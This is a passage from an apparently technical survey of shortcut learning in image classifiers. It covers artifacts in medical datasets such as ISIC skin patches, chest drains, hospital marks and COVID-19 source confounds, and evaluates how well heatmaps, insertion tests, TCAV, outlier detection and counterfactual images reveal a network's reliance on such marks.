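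Larger datasets can weaken a particular artifact, but they have not removed the problem. The network that did not rely on the horse tag had already been trained on more than a million other photographs. Collecting images more broadly can also make a mark less exclusive to one class. The Alibaba watermark, for example, appears in so many ImageNet classes that it is weak evidence for any one of them. But ImageNet-21k, which is many times larger than the standard ImageNet, had a stronger association between content and compression, and the networks trained on it were more sensitive to compression.

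Dataset size alone should make little difference, because the training loss is an average over images. If developers collect ten times as many pictures from the same websites in the same proportions, coverage and exclusivity stay the same, and so does the average benefit of using the mark. A larger collection helps when it adds marked pictures of other classes, or enough varied pictures for the network to learn the core features better. None of these audits followed a single strictly class-specific mark through networks trained on increasing amounts of data, so how much either kind of addition helps is still unknown.

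## Studies of medical images

The copyright tag in PASCAL VOC appears on about a fifth of the horse pictures. In a collection of skin photographs that researchers often use to train cancer classifiers, a class-specific mark appears in almost half the pictures of one class. Some other medical collections contain marks that are more common in one class but also appear in others, and some take each class from a different hospital.

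### Coloured patches beside moles

The ISIC Archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration contains magnified photographs of moles and other skin lesions. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) used 19,298 photographs of benign lesions and 2,506 of malignant ones. A coloured, elliptical patch lies beside the lesion in 8,973 of the benign pictures (46%) and in none of the malignant ones.

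Nauta and colleagues describe the patches as colour calibration charts. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019), which uses nearly the same images, calls them band-aids at one point. Neither paper explains why the patches appear only beside benign lesions. Perhaps the clinics that used patches contributed only benign cases, but this is a guess.

A rule that calls every lesion with a patch benign and every other lesion malignant would find all the cancers, but it would also misclassify the 54% of benign lesions that have no patch. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a malignant picture scores higher than a benign one, counting ties as half, would be 0.73.

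Rieger and colleagues trained the last layers of a VGG-16 network on the collection. Its AUC was 0.93 on all test images and 0.87 on those without patches. They also trained a network without any of the patched images, and its AUCs were 0.93 and 0.88. Since that network could not have learned to associate patches with benign lesions, most of the gap must have a cause other than reliance on the patches. One possibility is that the patched lesions are easier to recognise as benign.

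Nauta and colleagues measured how much a classifier relied on the patches by editing pictures. They trained a VGG-16 in much the same way and counted a lesion as malignant if the network gave it a probability above 0.4. To remove a patch, they used a second network that fills a hole in a picture with artificial skin. To insert one, they copied a patch from a benign picture into a malignant one.

| Test images | Share the network gets right |
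|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | 99.9% |
| The same images, patch painted out | 78.8% |
| Benign, never had a patch | 53.7% |
| Malignant | 88.6% |
| The same images, patch added | 19.1% |

Painting out the patch raised the cancer score of almost every benign lesion but changed the network's answer for only 21% of them. The network still classified these lesions correctly much more often than benign lesions that never had a patch. The patch itself therefore explains about 21 points of the 46-percentage-point difference in accuracy between patched and unpatched benign pictures.

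Inserting a patch had a far larger effect. The researchers used the 361 malignant test pictures in which the patch did not overlap the lesion. The network recognised 320 of these cancers before the edit and 69 after it, a loss of 78%. (The paper's text gives 69.5%, but that is the share of all 361 pictures, including those the network had already missed.)

Two controls help interpret this loss. When the researchers filled the same spot with artificial skin, the cancer scores did not drop in this way, so the loss did not occur simply because the patch hid something important. They also trained a network on images with all the patches painted out. Adding a patch cut this network's detection rate too, from 83.9% to 51.2%. The original network's drop was about twice as large, and the difference of 37 percentage points is a rough estimate of what training with the patches added. This effect of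 unfamiliar patches could also explain part of Rieger and colleagues' result, because a network that gives patched images low cancer scores will do well on benign ones.

### Which way the error runs

A doctor might use such a classifier to decide whether to take a biopsy. Because the patch appears only beside benign lesions, it lowers the cancer score and can cause the classifier to miss a cancer. A false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary biopsy, while a missed melanoma can go untreated until it is fatal. Marks that are more common beside malignant lesions, such as rulers, raise the score instead. Nauta and colleagues saw a few pictures in which painting over a ruler lowered the cancer score. Surgical ink can also mislead skin classifiers.

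The network misses these cancers only if somebody photographs a malignant lesion with a patch beside it. A clinic that does not use patches could instead see nearly twice the rate of false alarms measured on the full test set. The network correctly cleared 75% of the benign lesions in that set, but only 54% of those without patches.

Researchers usually score classifiers on this collection in three groups: benign with a patch, benign without a patch, and cancerous. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* uses these groups and describes standard networks as less accurate on benign lesions without a patch. The collection has no cancerous lesions with a patch, so a worst-group score can reveal false alarms on benign lesions that lack a patch, but not whether a network would miss a cancer because a patch was present.

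### Hiding the lesion

Parts of the ISIC pictures other than the patches also reveal the diagnosis. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, blacked out increasingly large parts of 2,594 ISIC pictures, and trained and tested a separate network on each version. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated this after replacing everything outside the lesion with the corresponding part of the average training image. The table gives the AUCs.

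| What the network sees | Original background | Average background |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Lesion blacked out, outline still visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Black box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Black box over about 70% of the picture | 0.711 | 0.598 |

The network still reached an AUC of 0.711 with the lesion and most of the skin around it hidden. Dermatologists who could see the lesions had scored 0.67 on a benchmark of 100 ISIC pictures. This comparison favours the network because it had trained on pictures from the same collection. The two tests also used different pictures.

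Some of the remaining accuracy may be legitimate. The researchers made the largest box bigger when a lesion did not fit under it, so the box can reveal that a lesion is large, which doctors do consider. The skin around a lesion may also contain medical information. But replacing the background lowered AUC by 0.11 when the largest box covered the lesion and by only 0.05 when the lesion was visible. The background therefore contained usable cues, and networks used them more when the lesion was covered. Since each network trained on the altered pictures, the experiment shows which information the pictures contain, but not how much a network trained on whole pictures uses the background.

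To find the source of these cues, Bissoto and colleagues recorded by hand which pictures contained dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink or patches. None had more than a modest correlation with malignancy. The researchers suggest that networks may combine many weak cues, but they think it more likely that the cues come from things people can't see, such as small differences in equipment or procedure. However, *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites an earlier study that found a strong correlation between lesion type and visible artifacts such as black frames and ruler marks.

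A mark can be harmful even if its correlation with the diagnosis is modest. The coloured patch appears only in benign pictures, but by the counts of Nauta and colleagues, its correlation with the diagnosis has a size of only about 0.30. This is because fewer than half of the benign pictures have a patch, and most pictures without one are also benign.

Bissoto and colleagues' results make it unlikely that one visible mark explains a network's high score on this collection. The network that Nauta and colleagues trained without patches scored about as well on the full test set as the original, which supports this. But adding a patch made the original network miss most of the cancers it had found. A mark can therefore be dangerous in practice even if it contributes little to the test score, and removing it may leave other shortcuts in place.

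### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. The drain is thus a result of the diagnosis, but some patients without a pneumothorax also have drains, so it is not strictly class-specific.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist looked through the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. He then checked the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

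Unlike the skin patch, the drain appears with the disease, so the patients at risk are those without a drain. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, but a treated one is usually benign. The network's overall AUC of 0.87 is a poor measure of its performance on untreated patients, because most of the pneumothorax cases in the test had already received treatment.

The gap between the two groups does not prove that the network used the drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the cases with drains to have more reliable labels, and a large pneumothorax may be easier to see and more likely to need a drain. X-rays of patients without a pneumothorax provide better evidence. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks gave a higher probability of pneumothorax to images with a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

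*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) found a similar but smaller effect in MedCLIP, a model that learns from medical images and text. In its late layers, average confidence reached 0.35 to 0.41 for images with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for those without. Among images without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. The disease therefore had more effect than the drain in this model.

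Networks can also learn to recognise pneumothorax without relying much on chest tubes. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes a network that performed about as well on images without chest tubes as it did overall. The researchers used it, together with a program that reads radiology reports, to search 20,000 X-ray studies for pneumothoraces the reports had not mentioned. A radiologist confirmed nine cases.

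### Hospital marks in pneumonia X-rays

In the next case, the mark is the general look of one hospital's images. For *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to recognise pneumonia, using X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had published ChestX-ray14. They also tested the networks on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana.

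Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. In the pooled data, the visual features of an NIH X-ray are therefore almost specific to the class "no pneumonia". Of the NIH X-rays, 98.8% belong to that class, and these make up 80% of it. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set.

A network trained on both hospitals' X-rays scored 0.931 on this pooled test set. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone. The pooled score is higher than both because ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients also raises it. On X-rays from Indiana, the network scored 0.815.

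Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to show left and right were an important cue. Erasing them would not hide the hospital, however, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

Zech and colleagues tested whether differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals cause networks to use the hospital as a cue for pneumonia. They assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

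| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals, the better the networks did at those hospitals. In Indiana, all four networks trained on unequal rates did worse than the one trained on equal rates. This can't be fully explained by the fact that Mount Sinai labeled possible cases as pneumonia more readily than the other hospitals, because performance in Indiana also fell when most of the cases came from NIH. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, so the improvement at the training hospitals is the clearer result.

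Training and using a network at a single hospital would not necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network made no errors on a test set when identifying whether portable X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%, respectively.

### A separate source for each class

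Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of infected patients, so they often combined a new collection of positive cases with an older collection of negative ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reconstructed such a dataset, with 408 positive X-rays taken mainly from figures in publications and from websites, and negatives from ChestX-ray14. In a dataset like this, any systematic difference between the sources appears in every image of one class and in none of the other.

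The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, whose positive and negative cases came from the same region but from different collections. These networks also did well on their own held-out images and poorly on the other dataset, so taking both classes from one region was not enough to make performance carry over. Performance still dropped on the other dataset when they used simpler networks, or when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

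The researchers then edited the images to test particular cues. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative X-ray and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these raised the odds for the negative X-ray more than the marker did, and none lowered the odds for the positive one as much. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative X-ray, where they tended to be in the positive ones, also raised the odds.

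The marker swap covers only one pair of images, and the drop on the other dataset does not show which cue the classifier used, but together they are stronger evidence than either alone.

CT scans have a similar problem. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset. It warns that when positive and negative scans come from different sources, systematic differences between those sources are very likely to mislead a model, especially if accuracy on the original source is unrealistically high.

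### The outline of the brain

*Pfungst and Clever Hans* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) reports a shortcut in a widely used collection of brain scans, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. The researchers selected 990 MRI scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They suspected that the shortcut came from skull-stripping, a standard step in which software deletes everything outside the brain. This step leaves a sharp artificial edge around the brain in scans of both classes.

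The researchers trained the same type of network on scans with and without skull-stripping. They also reduced the scans to pure black and white at three brightness thresholds, which removes the differences in grey between tissues. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Version of the scan | Whole head | Brain only |
|---|---|---|
| Original greys | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
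| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Tinauer and colleagues found that skull-stripping raised accuracy by about ten percentage points on images with their original grey levels. In skull-stripped images, removing the grey levels barely changed accuracy. The heatmaps concentrated on the edge of the brain, and the researchers conclude that the networks relied mainly on volume and shape rather than tissue texture, which they call a Clever Hans effect.

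The brain scans are a much weaker case than the skin patches, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain. A network that responds to the brain's shape may be using a real sign of the disease, and the paper names atrophy as one of the main contributors. The black-and-white scans also show only that shape is enough to reach this accuracy. A network trained on the original greys may use something else, and the most relevant regions in its heatmaps overlapped by no more than 17% with those of the networks trained on black-and-white brains. One could separate the artifact from the atrophy by running different skull-stripping programs on the same scans and checking whether the predictions change.

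### How common the problem is

These cases don't show how common class-specific artifacts are in medical datasets in general, because researchers usually studied collections they already had reason to suspect. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* compares collections of COVID-19 X-rays using networks, called detectives, that each test whether one feature, such as sharpness or contrast, separates the classes better than chance. Both features did so in COVIDx, an early public collection made by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. Four collections are too few to estimate a general rate, and the three without these shortcuts could still contain others.

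Automated screening could make larger surveys practical. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, a free tool that computes statistics for large X-ray collections and suggests which images a person should check. To measure prevalence, researchers would have to apply such tools to randomly chosen collections or to all public ones. They would also have to report the coverage and exclusivity of each mark, since one cannot tell from a count of artifacts how many are associated with a diagnosis.

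### Comparing the three designs

The studies above test classifiers in three main ways: at another hospital, on separate subgroups, and on edited images. Each test would lead to a different assessment of the skin classifier.

A test at a clinic that never uses patches would reveal the false alarms but none of the missed cancers, which would show up in a test at a clinic that puts a patch beside every lesion. An external test therefore measures performance under the conditions of one place. A drop in performance could also come from differences in patients, labels or equipment, and Zech and colleagues point out that these differences can raise an external score as well as lower it.

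A good score on another hospital's data does not rule out a shortcut, because that data may contain the same one. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a COVID-19 classifier could use either as a shortcut there too. In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues trained networks on ISIC pictures with the largest black box. The networks scored 0.715 on a different collection, slightly higher than the 0.711 they scored on ISIC itself, so whatever information they used was available in both.

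Scoring subgroups is better for finding which patients a model fails. It revealed the weakness on untreated pneumothorax, which neither a single overall score nor an external test would have located. But somebody has to record the mark first. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that subgroups based on recorded attributes miss failures caused by image characteristics that nobody recorded. Clustering sometimes helps. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped pneumothorax cases by their representation in the network, 17% of the cases in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the same method did not separate the subgroups that mattered.

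Subgroup scores can also mislead when some groups are harder to classify than others, as with Rieger and colleagues' comparison network. They leave out the group that has no images.

Editing can supply images for that group, and is the only one of the three designs that changes the mark while keeping the patient the same. It works well for patches and left-right markers but less well for the look of a hospital's X-rays, which is spread over the whole image. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative network to make whole negative X-rays resemble positive ones and the reverse, but it altered the lungs along with the markers and borders. Edits can also introduce something unfamiliar, so the random patches and the network trained without skin patches were useful controls. Even a clear result does not show how many real patients the error would affect, which depends on how often the mark appears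 in practice.

When researchers can't edit a mark out of the images, they can change the training data instead, as Zech and colleagues did by varying the pneumonia rates. Their comparison required thousands of X-rays of both classes from each hospital. In the COVID-19 dataset that DeGrave and colleagues reconstructed, each source supplied only one class, so researchers could not balance the sources by selecting images from it.

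## Tests of whether the reliance can be detected

An auditor may want to confirm that a network relies on a mark they already suspect, or may have only the network and its data and want to find out whether there is anything to suspect. A tool can do the first job well and be almost useless for the second. Nauta and colleagues already suspected coloured patches, so they could test for reliance by editing the patches into skin photographs. Nobody suspected the blue padding around PASCAL's aeroplane images until SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps, revealed it.

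### Inserting and removing a suspected mark

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn the insertion test into a score. They take images that lack the mark and that the network does not assign to the mark's class. They add the mark to each and count how many the network now assigns to that class:

score = P(network outputs the class with the mark added | it did not do so before).

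Researchers planted marks in one class at a time and trained networks on the resulting images. They counted a network as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every mark and every class.

Changing the mark and observing what the network does gives the most direct evidence of reliance. The test needs no access to the network's weights, so an outsider can run it on a classifier that returns only predictions.

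A removal test erases the mark from images that have it. As the worked example showed, the prediction may stay the same even if the classifier uses the mark, because the rest of the picture is also enough. Removing a watermark is also harder to do well than adding one, which only means painting over pixels. Anders and colleagues point out that an opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it, so whoever erases it has to invent what was there.

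The main weakness of both tests is that an edited image may be unlike any real one. A pasted tag can have unnaturally sharp edges, hide part of the object, or sit where no real tag would. The network has never trained on such pictures, so its output may change for reasons unrelated to reliance. Anders and colleagues define a general measure of sensitivity as the average size of the change in a network's output when the mark is added, which includes any change caused by unrealistic editing. Counting only the predictions that move to the mark's class is stricter, but it makes no difference when there are only two classes, since every changed prediction goes to the other class.

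A better safeguard is to test the same edited images on a network trained without the mark, as Nauta and colleagues did with the skin patches.

If a pasted tag changes no predictions, the experimenter has ruled out reliance only on that copy of the tag, at that size and in that place. The network may have learned the tag together with the lighting or compression of the original website's photos, which the pasted copy lacks.

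### Heatmaps scored against a known shortcut

When researchers plant a mark, they know where a correct heatmap should be bright. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in a dataset against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When the trained network was shown these backgrounds without animals, it classified 97% of them as the animal they had been paired with, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

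The researchers compared the heatmaps of 15 methods with an ideal map that marks only the background. They measured structural similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of one method scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second reference map, but that map was weighted by each method's own heatmap of the bare background, so the comparison is partly circular. Most of the methods could therefore show a large background that the researchers already knew about.

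The 2022 study used smaller and subtler marks: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. The pictures were hand X-rays sorted into five stages of growth, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The researchers tested four ways to compute a heatmap:

- The gradient measures how much the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the picture.
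- Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a black image to the picture.
- Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

The table gives the similarity between the heatmap of a tagged picture and a map that marks only the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, reliant network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, reliant network | Dogs, normal network |
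|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps of reliant networks marked the tag, but the heatmaps of normal networks, which had shown no reliance in the insertion test, also marked it to a large extent. On the dog pictures, the two sets of heatmaps were almost the same. A heatmap that is bright on a tag is therefore a reason to run an insertion test, but cannot replace one. For the blurred background, no method scored above 0.35 on any dataset, even with a reliant network.

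In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested a wider range of methods on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images and to none of the negative ones. The test images carried the marks in the same proportions. AUC rose with the share of positive images that were marked and came close to 1 when all of them were, so relying on the mark improved the score on the ordinary test.

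Each heatmap was scored by the share of the mark that its brightest 10% of pixels covered. A random heatmap would score about 10%. The test used only images whose prediction changed when the mark was added or removed, which ensured that the mark affected the prediction. A second test measured whether the heatmap changed when the prediction did.

SHAP did best among the methods that can explain an existing network. It estimates how much each patch of a picture contributes by hiding different combinations of patches. It was very good at finding the tag, which is small enough to fit inside one patch, and worse at finding the lines. Attri-Net, a classifier that draws a map for each disease and then bases its prediction on the maps, gave the most balanced results. But an auditor cannot use Attri-Net to explain somebody else's network, because it replaces the network.

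Guided backpropagation covered the mark about equally well whether or not the network relied on it. In the table above, too, this method gave the highest score for nearly every network, reliant or normal. Adebayo and colleagues had found in 2020 that some methods altering the backward pass give nearly the same heatmap after the network's higher layers are reset to random weights, so such a heatmap depends mostly on the picture.

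These benchmarks favour the heatmaps. Sun and colleagues needed to have the mark and be able to insert it in order to choose images on which it changed the prediction. An auditor who could do the same could learn that the network relies on the mark without a heatmap. Some of their scores at full coverage are missing because the mark did not change the prediction on any image, which is puzzling because reliance should be greatest there.

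### Heatmaps of pictures without the mark

An auditor who doesn't know about a mark will probably look at pictures that lack it. In the logistic regression from the theory section, the score is wx + va + b, and a is 0 for an unmarked picture, so the mark's contribution, va, is 0 however large v is. A heatmap that divides up the score correctly will show only the core features. The heatmap is accurate for that one prediction, but the auditor would be wrong to assume that the network treats other pictures the same way.

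If a mark appears in a fraction c of its class's pictures (its coverage), the chance that n randomly chosen pictures of that class all lack it is (1 − c)ⁿ. At 20% coverage, five pictures all lack it 33% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing the mark at least once, an auditor needs 14 pictures of that class at 20% coverage and 149 at 2%. Because pictures of other classes never show the mark, an auditor who samples from a whole dataset of 1,000 equal classes would need about 15,000 pictures for the same chance, even at 20% coverage.

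Looking at the network's mistakes is even less likely to reveal the mark, because the network usually gets marked pictures right. In the worked example, none of the 200 marked pictures is among the errors. A person can still notice that the errors lack the mark, but may need to know already that the mark is common. The radiologist who saw that the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drains knew that drains were usual.

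In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps reveal a network's reliance on an unknown tag by comparing heatmaps of untagged pictures from reliant and normal networks. If the two look alike, an auditor can't detect the reliance from them. The similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other methods, and the researchers concluded that the heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag. But by their own rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so most of the heatmaps differed. These differences would still be little help in practice, because two networks with different random starts can also produce different heatmaps, and an auditor has no normal network to compare with.

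Other kinds of explanation have the same limitation. TCAV measures how much a class's score rises when a network's internal representation moves along a concept vector, the direction that separates pictures with some feature from pictures without it. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they could not statistically distinguish the reliant network from the normal one. Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a given prediction, can identify tagged training images, but only if the auditor starts from a tagged picture.

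### What people conclude from explanations

A heatmap is useful only if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion. To test whether people do, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built a bad classifier. They trained a logistic regression on features that an existing network extracted from 20 pictures of wolves and huskies. Every wolf picture had snow in the background and no husky picture did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

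The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with explanations that marked the most influential regions, and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each answer named the snow or the background.

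Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The change is large, but the sample is small and no control group answered twice without seeing explanations.

The task was also easier than most audits. Snow is a large and familiar part of a picture, and the classifier's two errors were on pictures that expose its rule. If snow had appeared only with wolves in the test pictures too, there would have been no husky in snow to show the students. Almost half of the students had suspected the snow before they saw any explanation, so the explanations confirmed their suspicion.

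Later studies gave less encouraging results. In a 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. For a normal model, the median ratings were 4 with gradient heatmaps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on the background, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for this model did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong. Testers could not rely on wrong predictions to detect a class-specific artifact, because a model that uses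 one is mostly right on ordinary test pictures.

In a 2022 study with 200 participants, Adebayo and colleagues separated the two questions by telling one group which misleading signals the model might use and telling the other group nothing. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale.

| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
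|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew what to look for and used TCAV gave the reliant model a median rating below the midpoint. Explanations made participants who knew nothing about the signals more doubtful of the reliant model, but did not lead them to reject it. They rated it 4 from its predictions alone and 3 with any of the explanations, a difference the study reports as statistically significant. The normal model also got a 3 when participants saw influential training images, so that method seems to have lowered trust in general.

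*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more favourable view. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on how well they expose signals that are unknown in advance, and according to its subtitle, some may be effective. The two positions are compatible, because explanations from reliant and normal models may differ measurably even when someone who has only one model can't tell from them that anything is wrong.

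### An outlier test on internal activations

Some automatic tools need no suspicion to start from. Spectral signatures, a test that Tran and colleagues developed against backdoor attacks, looks for odd images within each class:

1. Run all the training images labelled with one class through the network and record each one's internal activations, a long list of numbers. Subtract the class average.
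2. Find the direction in which these lists vary most.
3. Score each image by the square of its distance from the average along that direction. The images with the highest scores are the suspects.

Suppose eight airplanes lie at 0 along this direction and two birds that an attacker has labelled "airplane" lie at 10. The average is 2, so the airplanes score 4 and the birds score 64.

Anders and colleagues tried the test on two versions of CIFAR-10, both with the same grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels. In the first, they put the patch on 25% of the airplanes and left the labels correct, as with a natural class-specific artifact. In the second, they put it on 10% of all images and changed the labels of those images to "airplane", as in a backdoor attack. They measured how well the outlier score separated images with the patch from images without it. The AUC was 1.0 for the relabelled images and only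 marginally above 0.5, or chance, for the correctly labelled ones.

The artifact is hard to detect when the labels are correct, because the test finds images that don't belong in their class. A patched bird labelled "airplane" differs from real airplanes in almost everything the network has learned to represent, so it stands out even though the patch is tiny. The activations of a patched airplane vary with its shape, angle and background, like those of any other airplane. The patch adds only a small shift, which may not lie along the direction of greatest variation.

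The contrast is clear, but the experiment leaves some doubt about its cause. About 5,000 images carried the patch in the backdoor version and 1,250 in the other. The networks were also weak, with accuracies of 46.6% and 49.1% on clean images. Most importantly, the researchers do not report an insertion test, so the network may not have learned the correctly labelled patch at all. This is plausible, since Turner, Tsipras and Mądry found in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that a corner pattern at the same coverage of CIFAR-10 usually had little effect. If so, the test missed the marked images, but there was no reliance on the patch to detect.

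Anders and colleagues did know which networks had learned the mark in the tinted-digit experiment, so those networks are a fairer test of a search tool. SpRAy's separability score was high for five of the networks that strongly favoured the digit tinted in training (0, 3, 6, 7 and 9) and close to zero for the two that had barely learned the tint (2 and 4). The score was low for the network trained with tinted 8s, although that network also misclassified many tinted digits as 8s. It was high for the network trained with tinted 1s, where the tint caused comparatively little confusion. This is a reasonable record for a large and uniform mark, but a low score did not guarantee that a network had not learned the tint.

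ACE, which cuts pictures into segments and treats recurring segments as candidate concepts, can also be used when no one suspects a particular mark. Adebayo and colleagues ran its first step, segmentation, on pictures with planted marks. It isolated the hospital tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. The later steps cannot test a mark that never becomes a segment.

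### Generated counterfactual images

To make a counterfactual image, a generative network redraws a picture until the classifier's prediction changes. The auditor then compares the two versions to see what had to change. If a hospital tag appears whenever the network turns a healthy X-ray into a diseased one, the classifier may be relying on the tag, even if nobody had proposed that beforehand. The comparison also shows what changed in a region that a heatmap would only highlight.

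The benchmark by Sun and colleagues included one counterfactual method, Gifsplanation, which was not among the two best. Attri-Net also uses a counterfactual generator to draw its maps, and it was the only method to show the bright vertical lines in an easily readable form. This suggests that counterfactual generation can show marks that other methods blur, at least when the classifier is built around it.

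Counterfactual images have limits similar to those of insertion tests, and they give the auditor less control. The auditor doesn't choose what the generator changes, and it can change several things at once, as in the COVID-19 study, so the auditor still has to find out which change mattered. A generator that can't draw small lettering will also never produce a watermark. Counterfactual images are therefore best used to find candidate marks, which the auditor can then check one at a time with an insertion test.

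### Tools that put shortcuts into words

Since 2025, several tools have used language models to name possible shortcuts. *SpurLens* (2025) tests multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures. It uses GPT-4 to list objects and backgrounds that commonly appear with a target object, and a separate detection program to find these cues in a collection of pictures. *SpurLens* then compares the model's accuracy on pictures with and without each cue and reports the cue with the largest gap.

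The list is limited to cues that GPT-4 can predict. It might well include hurdles for horses, but is unlikely to include the copyright tag of a horse-themed website. Ravuru and Srivastava also object that the comparison measures correlation, not the effect of the cue itself. Pictures with hurdles may show horses in poses that are easier to recognise, as seems to have happened with the PASCAL network.

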